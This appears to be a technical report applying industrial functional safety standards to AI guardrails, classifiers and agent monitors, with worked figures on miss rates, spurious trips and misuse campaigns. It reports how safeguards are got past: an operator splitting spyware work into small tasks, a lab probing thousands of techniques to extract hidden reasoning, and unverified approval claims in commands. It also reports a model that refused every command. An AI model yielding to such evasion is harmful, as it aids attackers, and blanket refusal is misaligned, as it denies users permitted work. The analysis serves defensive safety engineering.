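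The table applies the wording of each standard to three chatbot answers, although ISO wrote the second and third standards only for road vehicles.

| Standard | Hazards covered | Wrong dose, caused by a hardware fault | Wrong dose, with no fault in the system | Correct pathogen method, given to a malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Any potential source of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if delivery counts as the hazardous event |
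| ISO 26262 | Those caused by malfunctioning behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Those caused by functional insufficiencies | No | Yes | No |

A developer who wants to treat a competent model as hazardous equipment should therefore start from IEC 61508. Against that standard, the objection fails.

### Where the press comparison breaks down

A light curtain on a press can protect hands without interfering with the work because the operator never needs a hand under the ram while it is falling. But a model's useful output and its hazardous output can be the same text. For example, a web server's maintainer may need a program that exploits a flaw in the server to confirm the flaw and test a repair, while a thief needs the same program to break in. If 1,000 people send the same request for this program, and 990 are maintainers and ten are thieves, a classifier that reads only the text has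 to block all of them or none.

Separating the two groups takes information from outside the text, which Anthropic gets by making organisations apply for Mythos. Adler and Klaes describe a similar choice for a robot that works beside people. Engineers can permanently limit the speed and force of its gripper, which is safe but makes the robot less useful, or they can limit the speed only when a person is close. The second option keeps more of the performance, but it depends on sensing the situation correctly and on assumptions about the surroundings that nobody can fully list. Vetting customers also depends on assumptions, for example that the person typing is the person the company approved.

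Harm from text also depends on what someone later chooses to do with it, which makes it hard to set a target for the classifier. Suppose a service delivers five working pathogen methods a year. That means an attack every 20 years on average if one method in 100 leads to an attack, but only every 20,000 years if one in 100,000 does. The developer can measure how many methods the service delivers but has little evidence for choosing between those two rates, and the target depends on which is right.

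Safety standards cover some harm that depends on human behaviour. ISO 21448 has an example in which a car with driver assistance steers along a wrong path, the driver is not paying attention, and the camera meant to detect inattention misses it. All three have to happen together before anyone is hurt. Engineers can observe how often drivers look away, because inattention is common and drivers rarely hide it, but they can't observe intentions to build a weapon in the same way.

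A hazard analysis also goes out of date sooner for generative AI models than for presses. A press can keep the same force for decades, and a stronger press endangers hands in the same place. A new model, however, can do things that its predecessor could not. For example, a list of hazardous events written for a model that can only explain published software flaws would not cover a successor that can find unpublished ones. The developer may not have planned the new ability and may learn of it only by testing, so each more capable model needs a new analysis.

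Finally, recognising a hazardous output may take competence close to the model's own. A light curtain works without any understanding of metalwork, but a classifier that has to decide whether unfamiliar code would break into a server needs to understand the code. If the model is much better at programming, the classifier may miss what the code does. The difficulty is smaller when the classifier can go by topic, because it can recognise instructions for a nerve agent without assessing whether they would work. But then it also blocks incorrect instructions, textbook chemistry and questions from people who treat poisoning. A less competent guardrail can therefore keep its miss rate low if the developer accepts more spurious trips.

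### Removing competence from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Inherently safe design, the preferred first step in reducing risk, would mean building a model without the dangerous competence. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried this in part with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters introduced in October 2026. Because downloaders can leave out any classifier, changing the training was one of the few protections available. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), the company did not want a freely downloadable model to extend hacking ability beyond what any AI can already do.

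Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

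It then compared versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of its own choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for the model's predecessor and for an open rival from the Chinese developer DeepSeek:

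| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. If successful attacks fell in proportion to the score, the risk reduction factor would be 90.5 ÷ 81.0, or about 1.1, while even SIL 1 requires a factor of more than 10. The true factor is probably lower, because an attacker who fails with one flaw can try another.

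An external test also found that the released model was still strong at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level.

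The effect was probably small because hacking and ordinary programming share most of their skills. Both require reading unfamiliar code, predicting its behavior and testing the result. Moonshot wanted to keep those skills and largely did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A manufacturer has the same problem with a press, since a ram too weak to injure a hand is also too weak to shape steel.

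The result is weaker evidence about leaving dangerous material out of training from the start. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and leaving material out of the later stages does not erase what K3 had learned. Other hazards may also be easier to separate from general ability, which the Kimi comparison did not test. Growing a particular pathogen, for example, may depend on a few specialised facts that a developer could leave out without making the model worse at most other work.

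Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what attackers could already do, which is more modest than making the model safe. On its test, the released model scored below an open model that attackers could use instead. The removal has one advantage over a classifier, because the reduction in skill stays in the weights when somebody downloads them. An attacker would have to train the model on security material to undo it. The removal also hinders defenders, who use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own software.

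### Starting from hazards in context

Moonshot's comparison is evidence from a model's development, a kind of evidence that safety engineers find lacking in much of the work on AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York examined proposals for "alignment safety cases" from AI developers and researchers. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins and colleagues found that these proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model and rely on tests that find no dangerous behaviour. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

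They also criticise the proposals for concentrating on what a model can do instead of starting, as safety engineers do, from the system in its context. On this view, Kimi's 81%, like the force of a press, indicates how much damage the equipment could do, but the risk also depends on who can reach the equipment and what they can do with it. Moonshot tested the model on publicly known flaws, so much of the danger comes from organisations that have not yet installed the fixes. The same score means a higher risk for a hospital with old, unpatched software than for a company that updates its computers every day.

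Feakins and colleagues raise a related problem with proposals that count only catastrophes, such as an influential one that sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal, a known hazard in AI, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage is that large. IEC 61508 avoids this problem because engineers consider severity only later, when they estimate the risk.

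When developers cannot eliminate a hazard, Feakins and colleagues recommend reducing its likelihood or severity, including with guardrails. Their worked example is a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This ability comes from the model's training data, which they consider too large to clean completely. The developer therefore adds training based on human feedback, then further safety training for the harmful answers that remain. Someone responsible for the risk must then decide whether to accept what is left of it.

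This example does not entirely follow the paper's definitions, because it lists "CBRN capabilities" as a hazardous event. The capability is the hazard, like the force of the ram. The hazardous event is the delivery of a working method to someone who would use it as a weapon, and a classifier can act only on that delivery.

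## Specifying what a guardrail must detect and what safe state it must reach

A developer who wants to treat a classifier as a safety function needs a safety requirements specification, like the one engineers write before they build the shutdown function for a pressure vessel. It states what the function must detect, what it must then do and how quickly, and what condition the plant must reach. Jahanian (2025), in *What was Said, What was not Said*, notes that an effective specification can be hard to write even in the process industry, where safety systems have to comply with it. The industry's standard, IEC 61511, lists 29 items for the specification in one clause, according to a podcast from the engineering consultancy Kenexis.

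### The same specification for a vessel and a classifier

The table uses some of the main entries from *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a book on reliability calculations. *Safety Requirements Specification in a Capital Project Environment* has a similar list. The numbers are illustrative and based on a vessel that bursts at 110 bar and whose pressure rises by at most 1 bar a second.

| Entry | Shutdown function for the vessel | Classifier that blocks weapons-related answers | Is the classifier's entry exact? |
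|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | Overpressure bursts the vessel | The service delivers an answer that gives real help towards making a weapon | No. "Real help" depends on what the reader already knows |
| Measured quantity | Pressure in bar | The classifier's own estimate that the text is dangerous | No. There is no reference to check it against |
| Trigger | 80 bar | An estimate above 0.9 | The number is exact, but its meaning is not |
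| Action | Close the inlet valve | Withhold the answer | Yes |
| Response time | 15 seconds | Before the user sees the dangerous part | Only if the service holds back the whole answer until the check ends |
| Safe state | Inlet shut, pressure no longer rising | The user has not received the help | No. Earlier answers may have supplied part of it |
| Maximum spurious trips | One in ten years | One harmless exchange in 1,000 | Only if people agree on which exchanges are harmless |

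The vessel's response time follows from its other entries. The pressure takes 30 seconds to rise from 80 to 110 bar, so a limit of 15 seconds leaves a 15-second margin. The Petro Solutions, a consultancy, counts response time from the moment the process reaches the trip condition until the final device has finished moving, so the time a slow valve takes to move counts toward the limit. Timing is not a problem for a classifier if the service checks the complete answer before showing any of it. But many services display an answer as the model generates it, and to set a response time for these, the developer would have to know which sentence first makes the answer useful to an attacker.

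The trigger is the most misleading entry because it looks as exact as the vessel's. Technicians can check a pressure sensor against a reference gauge, and 80 bar means the same thing on both, but a classifier's score of 0.9 depends on the particular neural network that produced it. After the developer retrains the network, the same text may score 0.7, even though it is equally dangerous.

A developer can define the hazardous event more narrowly, for instance as "a complete production method for any chemical on this list". Reviewers would then agree more often about which answers count, but the function would no longer cover a chemical missing from the list or a method that leaves out one easy step. Engineers don't have to choose between exactness and coverage with the vessel, because the limit of 80 bar covers every cause of high pressure, including causes nobody has thought of.

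### Examples in place of a specification

Classifiers usually learn from examples that people or other models have labelled as dangerous or harmless. The TR 5469 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards treats this as a basic problem for checking AI. In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces a formal specification, so engineers have no individual statements against which to trace and test individual behaviours. The developer may also have a written policy on what to block, but the classifier learns from the labelled examples, which cover only some of the cases the policy applies to.

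This also makes it hard to correct one fault at a time. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks so that they don't interfere with each other, and can test each one separately. According to the same report, training data added for one risk can change how a model handles another. If a developer adds examples to stop a classifier from blocking toxicology homework, the classifier may also start allowing some questions about poisons that it used to block.

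According to the report, a vague specification is likely to undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification. The report suggests that developers make the specification complete by writing it in extreme detail, by covering the whole environment (for example with training data), or by doing both. Neither method has a clear stopping point for a model that answers questions on any subject in any language.

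The word "guardrail" can hide these gaps. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an introduction to a white paper on AI guardrails, asks whether the concept is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific, detailed strategies for controlling risk, especially for general-purpose AI. A specification table is one safety engineering tool that makes the gaps visible, because a developer who has said only that a product "has guardrails" would have to leave most of its rows blank.

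### Commands whose safety depends on the plant

Some entries can't be filled in from text alone, however well it is interpreted, because the same words can be safe on one occasion and dangerous on another. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) studied this problem in chat interfaces to industrial controllers in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. An operator might ask for a machine's speed to be set to 100 revolutions a minute, which is acceptable while the light curtain is clear but not while somebody is reaching through it. A model given only the command gets the same input in both cases, so any fixed answer is right in only one of them, which is no better than random guessing on average.

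The test had 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair used the same command in two machine states, and the command was acceptable in only one of them. In 12 pairs, the states differed in a single value. For example, opening the mixing tank's inlet valve was acceptable when the tank was 50% full but not when it was 96% full. The filling station's rules came from a real control program, and the researchers wrote the rules for the mixing tank and safety door.

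Four open-weight models judged each case with the command alone, with the safety rules added, and with both the rules and the current machine state added. Each model answered five times per condition, and its most frequent answer counted as its judgment. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

| Model | Pairs correct with command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
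|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The three successes without machine state were luck, because the models gave different answers to identical inputs. To check the successes with machine state, Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states within each pair. Mistral Small then reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11, so these models were responding to the values themselves.

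Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden that neither Mistral Small nor Mistral 7B could tell safe cases from unsafe ones when given only the command. Of the 50 cases in the full test, 33 were unsafe. Mistral Small refused everything and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34%. If most of the cases had been safe, Mistral 7B would have scored higher.

All four models are small, and the test is too small to show how reliable any of them would be in a factory. A more capable model might make better use of the machine state, but it could not tell from the command whether the light curtain was clear. A short conventional program that applied the rules to the machine state got all 15 pairs right. This was guaranteed because the same rules had defined the right answers, but it confirms that the rules and the state were enough to decide every case. Taukoor and colleagues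 therefore recommend a final check against the rules and the current machine state, with the controller's interlocks still in place behind it.

A specification for a guardrail should therefore list the information the guardrail receives as well as what it must detect. A sensor can supply the missing information about a machine, but for a question about a pathogen, the missing information includes who is asking and what they intend to do, which no sensor measures. The controller study included ten commands containing a claim that somebody had approved them. A guardrail can detect such a claim in the text but can't tell from the text whether it is true. The same applies when a chatbot user claims to be a virologist.

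### Harm spread over a conversation

A shutdown function needs only a vessel's current pressure, however the pressure got there, but a guardrail needs more than a chatbot's current answer. Suppose a weapon requires ten pieces of information, each harmless by itself, and someone with eight of them could work out the rest. A classifier that judges one answer at a time would allow all ten.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes a specification for the conversation as a whole, using ideas from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines on course. The state s at step t includes everything said so far, the condition of any connected tools and other accumulated context. The developer defines a set of safe states, S_safe, and the guardrail permits only outputs that keep the next state in this set:

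if s_t is in S_safe, then s_(t+1) must also be in S_safe

Control engineers call this property forward invariance. In the example, a state is safe if the user has fewer than eight pieces, so the guardrail would allow the first seven and block the eighth, even though the eighth by itself is no more dangerous than the first.

This corrects the safe-state entry in the table, since the safe state now refers to what the user has accumulated. The developer still has to define the safe set, which means knowing the ten pieces and recognising them in any wording. The guardrail also has to observe the whole state. A user who asks for five pieces from one account and five from another stays in the safe set on each account, unless a monitor connects the two.

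### Limits that are too tight

A developer could specify the permitted outputs instead of listing every dangerous one. TR 5469 describes a supervision function, also known as a safety cage, in which a conventional program calculates an acceptable range of outputs for the current input and keeps the AI's output within it. For a robot arm, the range might be a maximum speed for each distance from the nearest person.

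The range has to be wide enough to leave the AI something to decide. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple output limits can restrict a machine-learning component so much that its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself", and the AI then adds nothing. If a bank restricts its chatbot to 200 approved sentences, the specification is exact and staff can check every sentence, but a menu of 200 answers would work nearly as well and be much easier to verify.

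According to the report, a supervision function may not be feasible when decisions are highly complex or the system has learned new behaviours. Both conditions are common with general-purpose models. A supervision function is more practical for constraining an agent's actions, because a rule such as "never delete a customer's records" restricts the agent in only one respect.

Fixed limits also work badly for equipment that takes time to respond. A heavy vehicle may be within its speed limit and still be too close to a wall to stop. For such equipment, engineers need to calculate a region of states from which it can always remain safe. TR 5469 notes that these regions are usually conservative, so they rule out some harmless behaviour.

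### Blocking an answer and halting an agent

Defining a safe state for each safety function is "much more difficult than you would think", according to a Kenexis podcast, even for ordinary industrial plants. It is even harder for AI products because the same model may answer a question in one session and make changes to a company's computers in the next.

Blocking a chatbot's answer is the closest equivalent to cutting a machine's power. The answer stays on the company's servers, so the user learns nothing from it, and no task is left half finished. But the block is safe only with respect to the hazardous event in the specification. It also denies an answer to a doctor who urgently needs to know how a nerve agent affects a patient, which may be another hazardous event.

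A restricted mode can reduce this drawback. A security control reproduced on myctrl.tools describes a "safe mode of operation" for systems such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants, in which the system keeps running but performs only selected functions when specified conditions arise. Anthropic similarly sends flagged questions to a less capable model. This is safe only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help either, so the developer has to test that model against the same hazardous event.

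Stopping a model is riskier when it is working as an agent. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments to a new database and deletes each old entry after copying it. If a monitor halts the agent halfway through, each database holds half the appointments, and the staff may see only one database. Letting the agent continue might have been unsafe, but this stopped state is unsafe too. The developer can prevent this by having the agent copy and check every entry before deleting any, so that a halt at any point leaves at least one complete set of appointments.

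Robotics has the same problem. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that existing work on the safety of collaborative and mobile robots assumes a "fail-passive" safe state, which the robot reaches by stopping or losing power. This works for a wheeled robot, which stays upright when its motors stop, but a humanoid that loses power mid-stride can fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

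The specification for an agent's guardrail must define a safe state for each stage of a task. Before the agent starts, refusing the task is enough. Once the agent has changed something, the guardrail may have to let it finish the current step, undo the last step or hand over to a person. TR 5469 sets a related requirement for monitors of moving equipment, which must act while the equipment can still reach a safe state.

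### Recovery instead of refusal

A guardrail could also take over from the agent and return it to a safe state. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues for this because refusing to act can cause an accident, as when an AI driver refuses to steer while the car is heading for an obstacle. The paper adapts the safety filter from control theory, which checks a machine's proposed actions and replaces the dangerous ones.

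The method begins with a failure margin, ℓ, which measures how far the current state is from failure. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a state, V, is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have from then on if it does its best to avoid failure:

V = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of the minimum of ℓ over all future times

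If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and can't steer away. It needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 50 metres ahead, V is 10 metres. If the wall is 30 metres ahead, V is −10 metres, and the car will hit it even if it brakes immediately. The guardrail estimates V for each proposed action. It allows the action if the estimate is positive, and otherwise substitutes one from a fallback policy it has learned for avoiding failure.

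Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to do both jobs. In the first test, it steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles using only a written description of their positions. The table compares the model with three alternatives that each had full control of the vehicle.

| What steered the vehicle | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A controller with direct access to the simulator's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
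| The recovery guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A model trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The researchers then placed the recovery guardrail around three other language models, where it took over only when it predicted danger. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, that they had retrained for driving. This version could only stop the vehicle. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, and a real car at speed can't stop that way. The recovery guardrail increased the share of vehicles that reached the goal, while the retrained Llama Guard did not.

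Giving the stopping classifier a separate recovery policy barely helped. The classifier had learned to detect whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to steer away. This is like a shutdown function that trips at 109 bar on a vessel that bursts at 110 bar. The trigger, the response time and the action depend on one another, so a developer can't choose a classifier first and decide later what should happen when it fires.

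The other tests were less demanding. The shopping agent had a budget of $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. The guardrail met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. Without special training, GPT-4o also managed seven, and the Llama models managed four or five. In another test, the guardrail advised a driver simulated by a language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver that listened only to urgent advice. The researchers had given the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so this tested only whether it could persuade the driver.

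The guardrail is still far less reliable than functional safety requires. In the driving test, it missed 44% of the actions from which its fallback failed to recover, because it overestimated how well the fallback would perform. A safety function at SIL 1, the lowest level, may fail on at most 10% of demands.

The method also needs a simulator that reliably detects failures, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledge. Distance to an obstacle and money left in a budget can be measured, as pressure can, so the researchers could write exact specifications for those hazards. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a conversation is to enabling an attack. Refusal therefore remains the obvious response to a question about a nerve agent, and recovery is most promising for AI agents whose failures can be measured.

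### Emergency stops and withdrawn services

A developer who trusts no automatic safeguard might rely on being able to switch the whole service off. Machinery has long had a red emergency stop button for this purpose. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action can trigger the stop, that the stop overrides every other operation, and that the machine stays stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. The reset itself must not restart the machine.

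The standard classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". A power press with an emergency stop still needs its light curtain, because a person who sees a hand under the ram has no time to reach the button. Similarly, a chatbot can deliver a dangerous answer in seconds, and staff may learn of it days later. Shutting the service down then may prevent further dangerous answers, but it doesn't protect anyone from the first. A specification therefore can't substitute the shutdown mechanism for the classifier.

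Two other requirements are hard for a large AI service to meet: the stop must not create additional hazards, and nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. On a well-designed machine, the worst result of a needless stop is usually lost production. But if a hospital uses a model to sort urgent referrals, or a software company uses it to respond to an attack on its network, withdrawing the service can hurt people who had nothing to do with the original problem. The developer's staff would have to consider all those people before stopping the model, and would probably hesitate.

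Customers can make such a stop less harmful by keeping another way to do the work, such as a second supplier or staff who can take over. The developer can also stop only part of the service, for instance by disabling agents' access to tools while the model continues to answer questions. ISO allows this, because the designer decides in advance which section of the machinery each button controls. An AI service might similarly have separate stops for one customer, one tool, one version of the model and the whole service.

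No stop works on weights that people have already downloaded, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. ISO 13850 exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An open-weight developer is in a similar position with hostile users, and has to list the safe state as "none" in the specification before release. Beyond the model's own training, protection against these users has to come from outside AI, such as from controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

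### The price of sensitivity

Setting the vessel's trigger at 60 bar instead of 80 would give the valve more time but cause more spurious trips, because the pressure sometimes reaches 60 bar in normal operation. Any detector has this trade-off if its readings for safe and dangerous cases overlap, and the overlap is much larger for text than for pressure.

Taukoor and colleagues also gave their industrial commands to two ready-made safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3. Neither received the plant's rules or its current state.

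| Commands | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to bypass a protection, not flagged | 34 of 87 | 2 of 87 |
| Values outside the permitted range, not flagged | 31 of 35 | 8 of 35 |
| Unverified claims of approval, not flagged | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Commands that are unsafe in some machine states, not flagged | 28 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Harmless commands, flagged | 2 of 49 | 26 of 49 |

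Granite missed 29 of the 160 commands in the hazard groups (18%), while Llama Guard missed 102 (64%). But Granite flagged more than half of the harmless commands, and an operator whose normal commands failed that often would soon look for a way around it. These figures are not error rates for a working plant, because the classifiers never received the information that many of the answers depended on. In particular, Granite's 12 flags on commands that depend on the machine state aren't evidence that it recognised danger, since it would have flagged the same commands when they were safe.

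*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose adjustable threshold shows the trade-off within a single system. The monitor learns from recorded runs how an agent tends to move from one situation to the next, then estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe. It intervenes when this probability falls below the threshold, so raising the threshold makes it intervene more often.

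In a self-driving simulator, a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in one left-turn scenario it warned of a collision only 0.34 seconds ahead, too late to brake. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increased the warning time to only 1.76 seconds and caused false alarms on 75% of safe drives. At 0.7, the warning came 23.87 seconds ahead, but the monitor raised false alarms on every safe drive.

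The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. The monitor could respond to danger by halting the task, or by adding a warning to the model's instructions and letting the model try again.

| Response | Threshold | Runs with unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
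| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and retry | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour by a factor of nearly 16. It was the only setting to exceed the factor of ten required for SIL 1, but the robot then completed only about one task in ten. Warning the model preserved most of the completed tasks but reduced unsafe behaviour only by a factor of about three. A warning protects less partly because the model has to follow it, whereas a halt works whatever the model does. Wang and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs for each task, so more data might improve both options.

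In a service with many users, even a low rate of spurious trips produces many of them. Suppose 100 of every 10 million exchanges are hazardous, and a classifier catches 99 of them while blocking one harmless exchange in 1,000. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so more than 99% of its interventions are spurious. This is acceptable if a blocked user only has to spend a minute rewording a request, but much less so if each block halts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's appointments. The permitted rate of spurious trips therefore has to depend on the action the guardrail takes.

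## What counts as a demand, and how often demands arrive

The shutdown function on the pressure vessel has to act about once in ten years, while a classifier on a public AI service may have to act many times a day. In functional safety, that difference changes which reliability measure engineers use. For the AI service, but not for the vessel, they also have to decide whether a demand is one dangerous request or the whole project it belongs to.

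### Why the demand rate decides the measure

Suppose the shutdown function breaks once in 100 years on average and technicians test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for about half a year, so the function is out of order 0.5% of the time and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005. If overpressure occurs once in ten years, the vessel bursts once in 2,000 years.

If overpressures come 1,000 times a year, the first one after a fault bursts the vessel, usually within hours. Provided the plant repairs the function after each rupture, ruptures are then as frequent as faults, which here means once in 100 years. The same multiplication would wrongly give five ruptures a year. Engineers therefore use the frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) instead.

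The boundary of one demand a year is a convention, and Lundteigen and Rausand ask why it should lie there. An older definition in IEC's *mode of operation (SIL)* also required that demands in low-demand mode come at most twice as often as proof tests. The choice between PFD and PFH can matter a great deal near the boundary. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, point out that the process-industry standard IEC 61511 allows either measure in high-demand mode without explaining how to choose. Their example is a valve function that releases gas to a flare, with a backup device that fails one time in 100. The tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. At two demands a year the function needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2, and at 20 a year it needs 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The PFH target is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶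 per hour at any demand rate, which is only SIL 1.

Public AI services receive demands far more often than the boundary rate. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in one year, only some of those it banned for that reason.

Unlike a broken valve, a classifier that misses one request can still catch the next, so there is no hidden fault that lasts until a repair. The average number of misses is therefore the demand rate multiplied by the miss rate, however often demands arrive. But the result depends on the traffic as well as the classifier. Only an outage, such as a crash of the software that withholds answers, behaves like a broken valve.

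### Counting requests

The numbers in this example are invented. A service receives 1,000 hazardous requests a day, and its classifier misses 1% of them:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 misses a day, or 0.42 an hour

The ceiling for SIL 1, the least strict level, is 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, about 42,000 times lower than the classifier's rate. To get below that ceiling with the same traffic, the classifier could miss no more than one in about 4.2 million hazardous requests. A team that looked up the 1% miss rate in the low-demand column of the SIL table would wrongly conclude that the classifier already met SIL 1.

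The comparison is only rough. The PFH bands describe equipment that breaks down, but a classifier can miss a request without anything having broken, and it would probably miss the same request again. The bands also suit functions whose failure leads almost directly to a hazardous event, whereas most dangerous answers harm nobody because the reader is curious, incompetent or testing the service.

### Counting campaigns

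A person who wants to break into a network seldom gives up after one refusal. All the attempts that one person or group makes towards one harmful goal can count as a single demand, a campaign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service faces 20 serious campaigns a year, that each makes 500 attempts, and that the classifier misses 0.1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that a campaign succeeds at least once is

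1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A classifier that misses one attempt in 1,000 therefore fails to stop 39% of campaigns, or about eight a year. Even SIL 1 allows a failure rate of at most 10%. To meet that limit, the classifier would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 4,700.

The two units also give different answers about how much an improvement is worth:

| Miss rate per attempt | Misses a year | Campaigns that succeed | Successful campaigns a year |
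|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99.3% | 19.9 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 39% | 7.9 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4.9% | 1.0 |

Reducing the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% removes nine in ten misses but only about three in five successful campaigns, because at 1% most campaigns had several successes and needed only one. At lower miss rates, the number of misses and the number of successful campaigns converge.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 500 attempts were copies of one request, they would succeed or fail together, and a campaign would succeed about once in 50 years. Attackers who learn between attempts can do better than 39%. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab then ran a larger operation using the techniques that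 had worked. The miss rate from the test run would not have predicted the number of misses in that operation.

### From a successful campaign to harm

Process engineers have a standard way to allow for dangerous events that hurt nobody. They multiply the frequency of the event by conditional modifiers, which are the probabilities of the further things that must happen before anyone comes to harm. Suppose gas escapes from a plant once in 100 years, ignites three times in ten, and finds somebody nearby a fifth of the time. Then

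0.01 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0006 per year

which is one injury in about 1,700 years.

The same step applies to the eight successful campaigns a year. Suppose the answer works in practice half the time, the group then obtains the materials in one case in five, and it then carries out an attack in one case in ten. Multiplying these gives 0.01, so harm follows about 0.08 times a year, or once in 13 years. If the product were 0.0001, harm would follow about once in 1,300 years.

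Modifiers belong in the calculation only if the target is a frequency of harm. If the developer has set a limit on the number of dangerous answers delivered, multiplying by the modifiers makes the classifier look better than it is. Analysts can also count the same fact twice. If a campaign counts as "serious" only when the group has a laboratory, the probability that the group obtains the materials is much higher than one in five.

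One modifier can also be high while another is low. One of Anthropic's cases is a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, at a laboratory with high-containment facilities. Applicants like these almost certainly have access to materials but may be very unlikely to intend an attack. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biological cases meant any harm. Developers cannot observe intentions, so the modifiers for weapons are based mostly on judgement.

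### Which unit suits which hazard

The request is the better unit when a single exchange can do the harm, such as giving the wrong dose for a patient or encouraging someone to act on suicidal thoughts. The people affected mostly have no connection to one another, and each miss adds about the same expected harm, so halving the miss rate halves the total. For an agent, the equivalent unit is an action, such as a command that would delete a customer's records.

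For weapons development and network intrusion, it is better to count each campaign as a demand. Harm requires a project, the same people come back repeatedly, and a tenth working answer may add little to the first. Counting hazardous requests would also miss some projects altogether. In one of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian operator was building software to spy on people in Iran. The model refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well when the operator split the work into smaller tasks. Many of those tasks were ordinary web development, so a count of hazardous requests would leave them out.

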